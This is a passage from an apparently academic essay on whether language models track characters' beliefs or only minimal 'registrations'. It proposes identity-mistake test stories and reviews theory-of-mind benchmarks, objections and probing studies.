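A third kind of story uses a belief with a quantifier. For example, a dealer tells Kim that there are original paintings somewhere in the warehouse, where there have never been any. Kim wants an original, so she should go to the warehouse, but there is no painting there for her to register. Butterfill and Apperly treat beliefs like this as a second limit on the minimal model. These stories are a weaker test of a language model than identity stories, because registration gives no prediction about where Kim will go, rather than a definite wrong one.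 A record made of words could also easily link Kim to "original paintings" and "warehouse".

The wording of the question also matters, because Trott and colleagues found that "thinks" pushes models towards the answer that fits a false belief. The stories about Kim therefore ask where she goes, and avoid "thinks", "believes" and "knows". If the question were "Where does Kim think Dana is?", a model with this bias might answer "home" even when Dana has told Kim her secret. The model's records would then appear to be keyed to names, even though the verb caused the answer. Researchers could ask both questions about each story and check whether the pattern of errors stays the same.

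### How many stories it takes

An error on a single story could be an accident, so finding a pattern takes many stories. With 100 stories in each condition, the usual 95% margin of error on a proportion *p* is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100). The margin is largest when the model is right half the time. It is then 9.8 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. The margin for the difference between two conditions can reach about 14 points if their stories are unrelated.

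The hypotheses in the table predict differences close to 100 percentage points, so 100 stories would be plenty if a model followed one of them consistently. Real results are likely to be less consistent. A score of 50% when Kim is ignorant could mean that the model represents beliefs in half of the stories and uses registrations in the rest, or that it is guessing. Counting how often a model produces each pattern of answers across the three versions of a story helps to distinguish these possibilities, because a model that guessed between two places would produce any particular pattern only one time in eight.

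The calculation also assumes that the stories are independent. A hundred copies of the same plot with new names would give researchers less evidence than the formula suggests, so the plots should differ. For example, one could involve a pen name, another a disguise, and another a voice on the phone that turns out to be a neighbour's.

### Immediate and reasoned answers

Most adults who watched the two-coloured robot looked at the wrong box and then named the right one. Researchers can test a language model for a similar difference between quick and considered responses by asking it to answer immediately in one condition and to write out its reasoning first in another.

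The comparison makes sense because a standard model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If the first word of its answer has to be "home" or "warehouse", it must work everything out within that limit. If it can write other text first, it can state that Dana is the Fox and that Kim doesn't know this, then use both statements when it answers.

If a model has something like registrations available immediately and can reason about beliefs in writing, its immediate answers should show the limit more than its reasoned ones. Writing should also help more in stories where Kim doesn't know Dana's identity than in stories where she just doesn't see Dana move. For example, accuracy might rise from 30% to 85% in the first kind and only from 80% to 85% in the second. If writing helped equally with both, the model might just have needed more steps to reach an answer. The unseen-move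 stories also need to be hard enough to leave room for improvement, since a model that already gets 98% right can't gain much.

If a model's records are instead keyed to names, its immediate answers would already be correct when Kim is ignorant, so reasoning should help mainly when she is informed.

This prediction is less certain than those in the table, because a model that uses registrations need not also have a second, slower method. A model might use registrations even when it reasons at length, and so still give the wrong answer, or it might represent beliefs well enough to answer correctly without reasoning. Equal performance with and without reasoning would therefore be evidence against a two-systems account of the model, but not against the idea that it uses registrations.

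Existing results also show that more written reasoning isn't always better. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), models trained to reason at length generally did no better on theory-of-mind tests than comparable models without that training. Making two OpenAI models reason harder lowered their scores, while limiting the length of reasoning helped. Some of the errors seemed to come from matching the most likely option in a list, so there is reason to ask where Kim goes without offering choices.

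Other studies are more favourable to reasoning. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) used a test that depends on what models do, not just on how they answer questions about characters. Models that reasoned first did better overall, especially when the right action was to withhold information, though extra description in the scenario sometimes confused them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes thought-tracing, a method that organises reasoning around inferences about a character's mind. Thought-tracing produced shorter reasoning than leading models did and better results on several tests. Researchers should therefore vary the length and form of the reasoning before they conclude that it doesn't help with identity.

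Reasoning can also create a new error. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that models sometimes label a story a classic false-belief test in their reasoning. A model that did this could apply the usual solution, that people go where they last saw the thing they want, and predict that Kim will go to Dana's home. That prediction would be correct when Kim is ignorant and wrong when Dana has told her, so testing reasoned answers requires the informed version of the story as much as testing immediate ones does.

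## Objections to reading a language model's errors this way

We can infer what a model represents from its answers to the stories about Kim only if other causes wouldn't produce the same answers. Several other causes might, and some are more of a problem with language models than with people.

### Knowing how "believes" works

A language model learns from many sentences about what people think, including many about disguises, pen names and secret identities. From these it could learn that two names for the same person can't always be swapped after "believes that", much as it learns that "depend" goes with "on". It would then not infer from "Lois believes Superman can fly" that Lois believes Clark Kent can fly, even without representing anything about Lois. Because this restriction on names is part of how English works, any number of correct answers about what people believe might show only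 that the model knows how to use the word "believes".

Models seem to pick up conventions of this kind more easily than they learn to use what a character has seen. In the study by Trott and colleagues, the word "thinks" affected people and models to a similar degree, but whether the character had seen the object move affected people more than it affected any model. Only 14 models responded reliably to that difference, and the best of them got 74.5% of the stories right, compared with 82.7% for people. The sample didn't include the most capable models of the time.

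The best reply is to test whether the model can predict what people will do in situations it hasn't met before. Knowing how to use "believes" isn't enough to predict whether Kim will go to the house or the warehouse. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can be much better at judging what people know than at predicting what they will do. The researchers had language models draft two-sentence stories without words like "sees" or "thinks", and kept the 1,147 that all three human checkers approved. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. GPT-5, a model from 2025, was right 98.5% of the time about whether characters like Mary knew of the problem, but only 64.4% of the time about what they would do next. It did worse than chance, at 40.0%, when asked whether what they did was reasonable.

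Reminding a model of its own answer about what Mary knew often helped. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for predicting actions from 67.0% to 96.9%, so the model had been failing to use information it could produce when asked. Developers have since released much stronger models, and these scores are little evidence of what the newer models can do. But the scores show that a model can correctly answer questions about a character's state of mind and still mispredict what the character will do. However, the stories don't test for the limit on identity, because Mary has never encountered the mould and registrations would be enough to predict that she will pay.

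New test cases also have to stay out of the model's training data. Hu and colleagues warn of "training away", in which developers update a model on the very questions it got wrong. They compare this to fixing a multiplication program by adding each problem it fails to a list of answers, which raises its score without teaching it to multiply. They recommend testing openly available models, which stay the same from one test to the next.

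A critic could say that text also contains regularities in how deceived people act. That is true, but a regularity that held for pen names, disguises and voices on the phone, and gave a different prediction once a character learned the secret, would have to depend on how each character thought of each person. It is hard to say how a model that had learned such a regularity would fall short of representing beliefs. The objection is therefore strong against tests that ask what someone believes, but fairly weak against varied tests that ask what someone will do.

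### No effort to save

Apperly and Butterfill proposed a simpler model of minds because it would save people effort. Wagner and colleagues point out that language models don't have the same energy constraints as people. A standard model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so tracking registrations instead of beliefs would save it nothing. If saving effort is the only reason to use registrations, there is little point in looking for their limit in a language model.

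The lack of a trade-off makes it less likely that a model uses registrations, but any model that did use them would still have the limit on identity, however much memory it had.

A model might also rely on a simple record of what each character last encountered for reasons unrelated to effort. Training rewards whatever predicts text well, and in many stories a character is wrong about something only because she was away when it changed. The record would handle those stories, and mistakes about identity may be too rare for training to produce anything more complex. This is speculation, but *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) describes a program that predicts people's choices without explicitly representing what they are thinking. The program, Maia, plays chess and was trained on games between people. In positions with several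 sensible moves, it correctly predicts a person's next move about half the time.

The objection affects how much a failure should convince anyone. Suppose a model makes exactly the errors we would expect if it used registrations, and other causes would produce those errors one time in five. Someone who thought it 50% likely that the model used registrations should then think it 83% likely, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83. Someone who started at 5%, because models have no effort to save, should end up at only 21%.

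### Failing for the wrong reasons

Competence is what someone can do, and performance is what they do on a particular occasion. A model may be able to represent Kim's belief and still fail because of the wording of a prompt or the length of a story.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 openly available models with more and less demanding methods. For reasoning problems, they either had the model write out an answer or compared the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. For grammar, they either asked the model which of two sentences was better or compared the probabilities it assigned to the sentences. The more demanding method generally lowered scores, and the drop tended to be larger for smaller models. This difference by model size was statistically significant in three of the four areas studied. When they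 tested one model at several points in its training, the less demanding methods also revealed its abilities earlier.

None of these tasks involved other minds, but stories about mistaken identity could cause similar trouble. Hu and colleagues point out that people watching a scene can ignore what doesn't matter, whereas readers tend to assume that a writer mentioned each detail for a reason. A story that says Sam can't smell or taste what is in a transparent bag may seem to hint that she will have to rely on the bag's misleading label. Such details may mislead people too. In an experiment Hu and colleagues cite, people also did worse on altered false-belief stories that critics had used against language models, although the models did worse still. A fair comparison therefore has to test people on the same text rather than assume they would get everything right.

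The dispute over task demands in children and adults suggests matching the tasks as part of the answer. The versions in which Kim does and doesn't know the secret differ by a single name, so the length of the story can't explain a difference in the model's answers. Researchers could also end each story with "Kim goes to" and compare the probabilities of "Dana's home" and "the warehouse" as the next words, so that the model wouldn't have to compose an answer. Errors that came from the demands of answering should then become less common, while errors that came from registrations should remain.

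Matching doesn't remove every difference between the stories. When Kim doesn't know the secret, the model has to connect Dana with the Fox itself while keeping them separate in Kim's beliefs. The story about an unseen move doesn't require this. A model might be able to represent Kim's belief but fail when it has to do both at once, and no rewording would rule that out. Much of this objection therefore still stands, though it applies much more to failures than to successes.

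### Several strategies at once

A model might use registrations in some stories, look up names in others and represent beliefs in the rest. An average score wouldn't show this. Suppose two models each answer 100 sets of three stories. Both get every unseen-move story right and score 60% when Kim doesn't know the secret and 60% when she does. The two models could still be using different mixes of these methods.

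| Answers to the two identity stories in a set | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 20 sets | 60 sets |
| Wrong only when Kim doesn't know | 40 sets | 0 sets |
| Wrong only when Kim knows | 40 sets | 0 sets |
| Both wrong | 0 sets | 40 sets |

Model A seems to use registrations in 40 sets and names in another 40. Model B never shows either pattern. In the 40 sets it gets wrong, it answers that Kim will go to the warehouse when she doesn't know the secret and to Dana's home when she does, as if it had mixed up whom Dana told. Model B may well represent beliefs and sometimes misread the story, while Model A rarely shows any sign of representing them.

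Real scores vary in ways that suggest mixtures. Gu and colleagues found that models predicted actions much better in stories about healthcare products than in many of the other everyday settings, so an average over all the settings would describe none of them well. Models perhaps did better on the healthcare stories because safety training makes them more careful about health.

Counting patterns can't show whether a model combined two strategies within one story. If its probabilities for "home" and "warehouse" depend on both a record of names and a record of encounters, the answer reflects only the stronger influence. Researchers could conclude at most that a model behaves as if it used registrations in stories of a certain kind. They would also need to specify the kind of story in advance, since almost any set of errors fits some mixture of strategies chosen afterwards.

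People use mixtures too. Van der Meulen and colleagues list four misconceptions that they think AI researchers, including themselves, are prone to:

- Humans use a theory-of-mind module, so AI systems should as well.
- Every social interaction requires advanced theory of mind.
- All theory of mind is the same.
- Current AI systems already have theory of mind.

One objection to the idea of a module comes from brain-imaging studies, in which many regions contribute to reasoning about minds and the mix depends on the task. In everyday life, people also mostly follow scripts. If a colleague asks you to open a window, you may get up without thinking about her mind, and wonder about her reasons only when you notice that she is sitting closer to it. Performance also varies between people, who answer questions about mental states faster and more accurately when the characters and objects in a story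 are familiar from their own culture. So a model that sometimes takes shortcuts could still represent beliefs at other times, and the human score on these stories will depend on who reads them.

### Predicting without acting

Van der Meulen and colleagues argue that high scores on theory-of-mind tests may mean less for a language model than for a child. Children's scores are associated with other steps in their social development, but nobody has comparable evidence for models.

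Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) go further in *Position* and call most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models "broken". Their main example is rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who makes the same move 100 times in a row. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They measured how well a model predicted the opponent's next move, and also its regret, the difference between the best possible score and the score it got. Choosing at random gives an average regret of 1 point per round.

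| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Llama 2 nearly always predicted its opponent correctly but played little better than chance. The DeepSeek model, which its developers had trained to reason at length, played very well but predicted its opponent poorly. Psychologists assume that a person who can predict an opponent will use the prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume this of language models, so they should test whether a model adapts to others ("functional" theory of mind) as well as whether it predicts them ("literal" theory of mind). The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this mismatch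 between prediction and action the "knowing-doing gap".

These models are old now, and the game doesn't test for beliefs, since counting past moves is enough to predict someone who always plays rock. Riemer and colleagues also care little whether a model explicitly represents other minds, as long as it adapts to them. Their results therefore don't show that the predictions came from the wrong kind of process. But they undermine the idea that a single test can reveal *the* way a model represents other people. This applies to the stories about Kim, which only test a model's predictions.

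One remedy is to test the model's actions as well as its predictions. Suppose it has to send a courier to meet Kim when she arrives with the keys. The courier should wait at Dana's home if Kim doesn't know the secret, and at the warehouse if she does. If the model's predictions and its instructions to the courier show the same pattern of errors, both probably depend on the same kind of record. If only its predictions show the limit, researchers shouldn't expect the limit to affect what the model does.

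### Matching behaviour or matching computation

Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement about theory of mind in language models comes from researchers asking two different questions. Some ask whether a model infers the same mental state from an action as people do, which is a question about behaviour. Others ask whether the model uses the same computation to infer it. A model could match people's inferences without sharing their computation, just as a table of answers to multiplication problems could match a person's answers without multiplying anything.

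The test with Kim uses behaviour to find out what information a model's computation depends on. Kim's registrations are the same whether or not she knows Dana's secret, so a model that reliably changes its answer in the right direction must be using other information about her.

This leaves open most of how the model reaches its answers. It might have a general theory of how beliefs and desires lead to action, it might simulate Kim by working out what it would do with only her information, or it might go straight from features of the story to a prediction. Hu and colleagues list all three as accounts of how people understand each other, and any of them could produce the right answers here. The test could therefore show that a model doesn't rely on registrations alone, but not that it reasons as people do.

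If a language model's errors resembled people's, that would be weaker evidence of a shared computation than it might seem. Most adults looked at the wrong box in the film of the two-coloured robot, and psychologists still disagree about why. A model that made the same mistake could have the same limit as people, or it could have lost track of the colours.

Hu and colleagues want researchers to compare computations directly, but they warn that examining a model's internals won't by itself show whether the model represents beliefs. Researchers still have to decide what counts as representing a belief before they can recognise it inside a network.

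## How language models do on location, identity and point of view

By late 2025 the best language models did well on most stories about moved objects. But no published study seems to have given a model from 2025 or 2026 stories in which somebody believes that one person is two people, so the predictions about Kim, Dana and the Fox remain untested. Existing tests show other errors that models make, some of which could easily be mistaken for a limit on identity.

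### Moved objects and see-through bags

The psychologist Michal Kosinski wrote 40 false-belief tasks for *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). Each task had eight versions of a story. In two, a character had a false belief, and in the other six, a small change gave the character a true one. A model got credit for a task only if it answered every question about all eight versions correctly, so a model that always named an object's old location would have solved none. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, and the older GPT-3.5 solved 20%.

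Tomer Ullman had already changed some of Kosinski's earlier stories in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate" but made of transparent plastic. Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label. GPT-3.5 predicted that Sam would think the bag was full of chocolate.

This mistake isn't a sign that GPT-3.5 was using a minimal theory of mind, because Lucky, the imaginary observer with four principles, would get the story right. No opaque barrier separates Sam from the popcorn, so it is in her field and she encounters it. Anyone who tracks what people encounter should expect Sam to act as if the bag held popcorn. GPT-3.5 got the encounter itself wrong, so its answer falls short of both the minimal model and a full understanding of belief.

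The model may have followed the usual plot, in which labels mislead people. Or it may not have connected "transparent" with what Sam could see, which would be an error about plastic more than about minds. Keller and Eisenmann describe research that traced many of models' errors on such tests to a weak grasp of how the world works rather than a failure to represent beliefs.

Models newer than GPT-3.5 have also had trouble with what people can perceive. Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *CogToM*, adapted 46 tasks from psychology into more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. They tested 22 models, from Llama 2 (2023) to GPT-5.1 (late 2025). In one task, models must infer what characters know and do from what they could perceive. GPT-5.1 scored 62% on this task but 96% on one about hidden emotions, which children master later. If a model often misjudges what characters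 perceive, its errors about identity will be hard to interpret, because they may have the same cause.

### The same story in 192 versions

Well-known stories are poor tests because models have read them. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *T@MBENCH*, asked GPT-4 for an example of the Sally-Anne test, a famous false-belief task in which Anne moves Sally's marble from a basket to a box. GPT-4 wrote a story nearly identical to the original. The researchers therefore wrote new stories for their benchmark (a standard set of test questions), and others have done the same.

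Trott and colleagues also used new stories, 192 passages built from twelve scenarios with sixteen versions each. In every version, a character puts an object in one place and somebody else moves it to another. The versions differ in whether the character sees the move, whether the last sentence describes what she thinks or what she does, which place the text mentions first, and which it mentions last. Since each place appears twice and the order varies, a model can't succeed by picking the place mentioned most often or most recently.

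Trott and colleagues compared the probabilities that each of their 41 models assigned to the two places as the next word, rather than asking the models to write anything. The average model favoured the right place in 56.4% of the passages, when guessing would give 50%. Larger models tended to do better, by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, but the best model had 13 billion parameters and beat others more than twice its size.

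The models' probabilities also didn't fully account for people's answers. Trott and colleagues had answers from 613 people, who had each read one passage. For every model, knowing whether the character had seen the move improved predictions of these answers beyond what the model's probabilities alone allowed. People seem to use this information in some way that none of the models' next-word probabilities reflected.

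Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same passages to 17 openly available models and analysed the results for true and false beliefs separately. Larger models did better when the character had missed the move, but worse when she had seen it. The overall score still rose with size, which hid the larger models' greater tendency to name the old place whatever the character knew.

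Much of this depended on the verb. In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' statistical analysis, when the character had a false belief, replacing "thinks" with a verb of action cut the odds of a correct answer to about a third, which would take a model from 80% to roughly 57%. When the belief was true, the action verb helped. They suggest that models have learned how people use these verbs in conversation. Someone who knows that Bo went to the shop will normally say "Alex knows that Bo went to the shop", so "Alex thinks that Bo went to the shop" hints that Bo may not have gone. In one family of models whose training they could follow step by step, the bias towards treating "thinks" as a sign of a false belief appeared while the models were still learning to predict text. Training them to follow instructions then weakened the bias, and further training to reason strengthened it.

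A model with a general bias towards the old location will predict that Kim goes to Dana's home in all three versions of her story, and so will a model whose records are keyed to names. Avoiding the word "thinks" in the questions reduces this problem but does not remove it.

A fourth version of the story, in which Kim sees Dana leave home without a mask and go into the warehouse, would distinguish these two explanations. A model that looks up the name "Dana" should predict that Kim will go to the warehouse, where Kim last saw somebody the story calls Dana. A model that is merely biased towards the old place should still predict that Kim will go to Dana's home.

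None of the models in these two studies was among the strongest of its time. Stronger models have done much better on familiar tasks. On the CogToM tasks that also appeared in earlier benchmarks, average accuracy was between 90% and 100% for most questions, which is nearly too high for the tasks to distinguish good models from better ones.

Even so, extra events in a story caused errors. In one CogToM task, two people see a cabbage in a handbag and leave the room. A third person moves the cabbage to a briefcase. One of the two comes back, finds it there and moves it to a backpack. The other should still look in the handbag, where he last encountered it, so a record of registrations gives the right answer as easily as it does for Maxi. But the models scored about 15 percentage points lower on this task and on questions about what one person thinks another thinks than on simpler false-belief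 questions. The cabbage task also includes some questions about what one person thinks another thinks, so the extra move may not explain the whole difference. The lower score is still a reason to give identity stories a control with just as many events.

### What the "identity" questions ask

Two benchmarks have a category called "identity false beliefs". Both define such a belief, in almost the same words, as being misled about what something is because it looks, sounds or smells like something else. This is a mistake about type, like taking a sponge for a rock, so the category is not the missing test.

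Tong and colleagues give the example of three girls and a plate of fruit. One girl has never seen a banana, another has never seen a telephone, and the third knows both. If the first girl holds a banana to her ear, the right explanation is that she thinks it is a phone, whereas the third girl would be pretending.

The question is a good one because the same action needs a different explanation depending on what each girl knows. But it requires only one banana and one property it lacks. An observer with a minimal theory of mind could record that the first girl registers the banana as a phone.

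The story would involve an identity mistake only if the girl encountered the object a second time without recognizing it. Suppose she leaves her "phone" in the bedroom and her mother puts it on the fruit plate. The girl sees it there, thinks it is a piece of fruit she has never encountered before, and then wants to make a call. She should go back to the bedroom, but an observer who used registrations would expect her to reach for the plate, because that is where she last encountered the object.

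Another CogToM task concerns type mistakes, under a different label. Each question describes an object that people can recognise only by using two senses together, and the model must say what someone who lacks one of those senses would take it for. The average model got about half of these questions right. The questions themselves may explain some of the difficulty. Before the final corrections, the two people who checked each one agreed on the answer only 71% of the time, and the researchers found faults in more than a quarter.

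Chen and colleagues report separate scores for location and identity. They tested ten models, all from 2023, with one prompt that asked for an answer straight away and another that asked for step-by-step reasoning first. The table gives the percentage of English questions that some of the better models answered correctly. The human participants were graduate students, who answered in Chinese.

| | Location: immediate | Location: reasoned | "Identity": immediate | "Identity": reasoned |
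|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 91.0 | 91.0 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 88.5 | 89.0 | 87.5 | 85.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 82.5 | 72.0 | 80.0 | 62.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 75.5 | 81.5 | 77.5 | 60.0 |
| People | 97.0 | – | 100.0 | – |

GPT-4's immediate scores in the two categories are within a point or so of each other. This doesn't show that GPT-4 has no special difficulty with identity, because the items labelled "identity" involve type mistakes, and the minimal model predicts no special difficulty with those. We would expect similar scores whether GPT-4 used registrations or represented beliefs.

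The scores are also rougher than they look. The identity category has 40 questions about 20 stories, so one question is worth 2.5 percentage points, and the margin of error around a score of 90% is about nine points either way. The location category has 200 questions, but some aren't about beliefs. In the example Chen and colleagues print, Li Lei moves a sweatshirt from a cabinet to a handbag while Han Meimei is away. The question that counts towards the location score is where the sweatshirt is now, which a model would get right even if it ignored everyone's point of view.

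Tong and colleagues compare their benchmark, CogToM, with eleven others by listing the abilities each covers. Of those eleven, only Chen and colleagues' benchmark has anything under "identity false beliefs". The lack of a test for identity mistakes is therefore widespread. The field has largely taken its list of abilities from research on children, and on that list "identity" means what kind of thing something is.

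### Swapping one description for another

The closest thing to a test of aspectuality in language models is an older study by Wu and colleagues, which tested whether models represent the difference that "believes" and "wants" make to a sentence's meaning. They tested the largest versions of GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and BERT (340 million) on English. In their work on artificial languages, they also found that models had more trouble when an expression's value depended on its context.

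The test used pairs of sentences that differed in how they referred to the same person or thing. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" should count as equivalent. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" should not, because she may not know that Gagarin has been to space. Wu and colleagues used only names and descriptions that the model itself could connect, so a failure couldn't simply mean that it didn't know about Gagarin's flight.

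They then trained a classifier to tell from the model's internal states whether two sentences were equivalent. It was right 100% of the time for both models, but it could have achieved this just by detecting verbs like "wants". To prevent that, Wu and colleagues joined a sentence with such a verb to one without, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and changed one description at a time. The classifier then had to identify whether the changed description was within the verb's scope.

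Accuracy dropped to 50.4% for GPT-2 and 51.0% for BERT, where guessing would give 50%. With GPT-2, the classifier identified 85.3% of the equivalent pairs but only 15.5% of the others, so it mostly treated the descriptions as interchangeable. A simpler measure, the similarity between the models' representations of the two sentences, also did not differ reliably between the two kinds of verb.

Someone using registrations would treat the descriptions as interchangeable, but the result is weak evidence that GPT-2 used registrations. The classifier read a single summary of each sentence, so it may have missed information that was elsewhere in the network or in a form it couldn't use. Further experiments by Wu and colleagues suggested that such models can learn the distinction with extra training on meaning. We can infer little from either model about current systems, which are vastly larger and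 have had far more training.

Running the same test on a new model wouldn't fill the gap either, because the correct answer depended only on the verb. "Wants to meet" always blocked the swap, whether or not the woman in the sentence knew about Gagarin's flight. A model could therefore pass by knowing how such verbs work, without tracking what anyone knows.

### When a user says "I believe"

Language models make some errors about belief only when the user holds the false belief. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. In some, a user says he believes something and asks whether he believes it. The correct answer is yes even if the belief is false. GPT-4o got 98.2% of such questions right when the belief was true but 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early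 2025, fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

The newer models were right 95% of the time about a third person's false beliefs, such as what James believes, compared with 62.6% for the user's own false beliefs. A failure to separate what someone believes from what is true doesn't seem to fully explain the errors about the user's beliefs, because it should have caused the same trouble with other people's. A limit in how a model represents beliefs shouldn't depend so much on whose beliefs they are.

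A more likely cause is that developers train models to correct users who get facts wrong. A model with this habit responds to "I believe that the capital of Australia is Sydney" by mentioning Canberra, as if it had been asked the more usual question of what the capital is. This is a fault, particularly if a doctor wants to establish what a patient thinks before correcting it. But it is weak evidence about whether the model uses registrations, since a user who states a belief hasn't encountered anything in the story.

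How a belief is worded may also affect a model's response. People express beliefs in many ways besides "I believe", such as hedging, saying where they heard something, or taking it for granted while talking about something else. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) sorts these expressions by their form, the evidence they cite, how certain they sound and how formal they are, so that researchers can test how each feature affects a model's response. If a model goes wrong after "I believe" but not after "I've always assumed", it is reacting to the particular phrase.

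### Consistent answers about one story

If a model represents what a character believes, its answers to different questions about that character should be consistent. Chen and colleagues checked this with a stricter score, which counts a story as correct only if every question about it is answered correctly. Their false-belief stories have six questions each. People got 86.8% of the questions right, but all six right for only 59% of the stories.

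People got all six answers right more often than their 86.8% accuracy on individual questions would suggest. If their mistakes had fallen at random across the questions, they would have got all six right in about 0.868⁶, or 43%, of the stories. Instead, their mistakes were concentrated in certain stories, because someone who misreads who left the room will get several answers wrong.

The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered 42.8% of the English questions correctly. If its correct answers were scattered at random, it would have answered all six questions correctly for 0.428⁶, or 0.6%, of the stories. It did so for 1%. The model doesn't seem to have used a stable representation of each story to answer all six questions, although the calculation is rough because some questions are easier than others.

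Stronger models are more consistent, at least in what they say and do on their own account. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines whether a model's different outputs make sense as the results of one underlying state of belief. Early models' outputs often didn't, but highly capable models were coherent enough that treating them as having such a state predicted their behaviour well. The study used single decisions and concerned the model's own apparent beliefs, not those it ascribes to other people. Still, the findings make it less likely that a recent model would show Llama 2's scattered pattern on a story about Kim. Greater consistency would help researchers, since an inconsistent model won't show any of the predicted patterns clearly.

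### The view from another side of the table

CogToM contains two kinds of question about what somebody else sees, both posed only in words. In the easier kind, a die with a different picture on each side stands on a table, and the numbers of opposite sides add up to seven. You see the sun, which is on side one, and are asked what the person across the table sees. The answer is the snowflake, which is on side six.

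This is close to Level 1 perspective-taking, with some arithmetic added.

The harder kind uses four objects on a square table. From where you stand, a pencil is at the near left and a mouse at the near right, with a water bottle behind the pencil and an apple behind the mouse. Someone standing at the left side of the table sees, from his left to his right, the bottle and the pencil in the row nearest him, and the apple and the mouse in the row behind it. You both see all four objects, so tracking what each of you encounters won't distinguish the two views.

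The models' median accuracy on the two kinds of question together was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. For the questions like the one about the die, two human annotators agreed on the answer about 94% of the time. Tong and colleagues conclude that models have a basic difficulty working out what others perceive.

This conclusion may be wrong, because the harder questions require mentally rotating an arrangement, which Carruthers thinks is what makes such tasks demanding for people too. A model might represent that the man on the left sees the table differently and still get the rotation wrong. The English question is also worded in terms of what "you" would see from his perspective, so it could be a question about geometry that doesn't involve another mind.

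Researchers could check by asking what a camera at the left side of the table would record. If a model fails with the camera as well as the man, its problem is with spatial reasoning. If it fails only with the man, the problem seems to be with reasoning about people's points of view.

The 300 harder questions are also much less varied than their number suggests, because Tong and colleagues made them from five groups of examples by having a program replace the names of the objects. GPT-5.1, which helped to write questions for most of the other tasks, couldn't produce usable new ones for this one. A model that makes a consistent mistake with one layout will therefore repeat it dozens of times, which could be why the scores are below chance. In the example, one of the wrong options begins with the pencil and the mouse in the near row, just as you see them. Models may have tended to choose options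 that match their own view, but a low average score isn't enough to confirm this.

A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, could answer the same questions from a photograph of the table. It wouldn't have to build the scene from a description, but it would still have to rotate it. Tong and colleagues warn that putting visual tasks into words makes them less like the originals. The text results therefore don't show how vision-language models would do with pictures, or whether Level 2 would be harder for them than Level 1 if the geometry were equally difficult.

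### Answering at once and after reasoning

CogToM required every model to answer with only a letter, without any explanation. For the question about the table with four objects, a model had to work out the whole rotation before writing anything. People who want a useful answer from a current model usually let it reason first, and a model might fail this question in one step but solve it in four lines of reasoning. GPT-5.1's scores therefore show what it could do immediately, which makes them useful for comparison with people's quick responses but less informative about its best performance.

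Chen and colleagues compared ten models' immediate and reasoned answers. On the English questions about "identity", eight models did worse when they reasoned first. On the location questions, four did better, four worse and two the same. On a two-systems account of the models, reasoning should have helped more with identity than with location.

But this prediction is about identity mistakes, and the questions tested type mistakes, so the results don't count against it. The difference for each of the two versions of GPT-4 was also only one question. And the models of 2023 had not yet been trained with rewards for long chains of reasoning that reach the right answer, so their reasoning often went wrong. In one example from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 was asked how a girl would appear when her mother let her stay up late but told her to keep this from her little brother. It gave a sensible-looking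 explanation of why she would be pleased, but missed that she would have to hide it.

Of the models Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested, those trained to reason had the strongest bias towards false beliefs after the word "thinks". However, the study measured which place each model predicted as the next word, without letting it write any reasoning first. These models might well correct the bias if they could work through the story before answering.

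## What language models store when they track a character's belief

Researchers can also look for registrations or beliefs inside a model. When a language model processes a story, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token and revises the list in each of its layers. A large model may have 80 or more layers. In a process called attention, the model compares a token's activations with those of earlier tokens and copies information from the ones that match best. By the last token of a question, the activations have to contain whatever determines the first word of the answer.

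Researchers can test what some activations do by running a model on two stories, copying those activations from one run into the same place in the other, and seeing how the answer changes. Swapping the labels on two parcels in a sorting office is a similar test. If each parcel then goes to the other's destination, parcels are sent by label rather than by contents.

### Probes for beliefs

Some of the first evidence came from probes, simple classifiers that predict something about a story from a model's activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study in which Wentao Zhu and colleagues gave false-belief stories to two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Their probes could recover the protagonist's belief even when it differed from what the reader knew. Altering the activations along the directions the probes had found changed the models' answers, including on tasks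 not used to train the probes.

Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues found that such probes worked better on larger models and on models trained to follow instructions. But prompt changes that shouldn't have mattered could disrupt the activations' information about a character's belief, while their information about reality stayed fairly stable.

A probe could show that a model's activations contain "home" as the place where Kim thinks Dana is, but not whether the model has linked that place to the woman, to the word "Dana" or to something else. To find that out, researchers have to work out how the model gets from the story to the answer.

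### Tags and lookbacks

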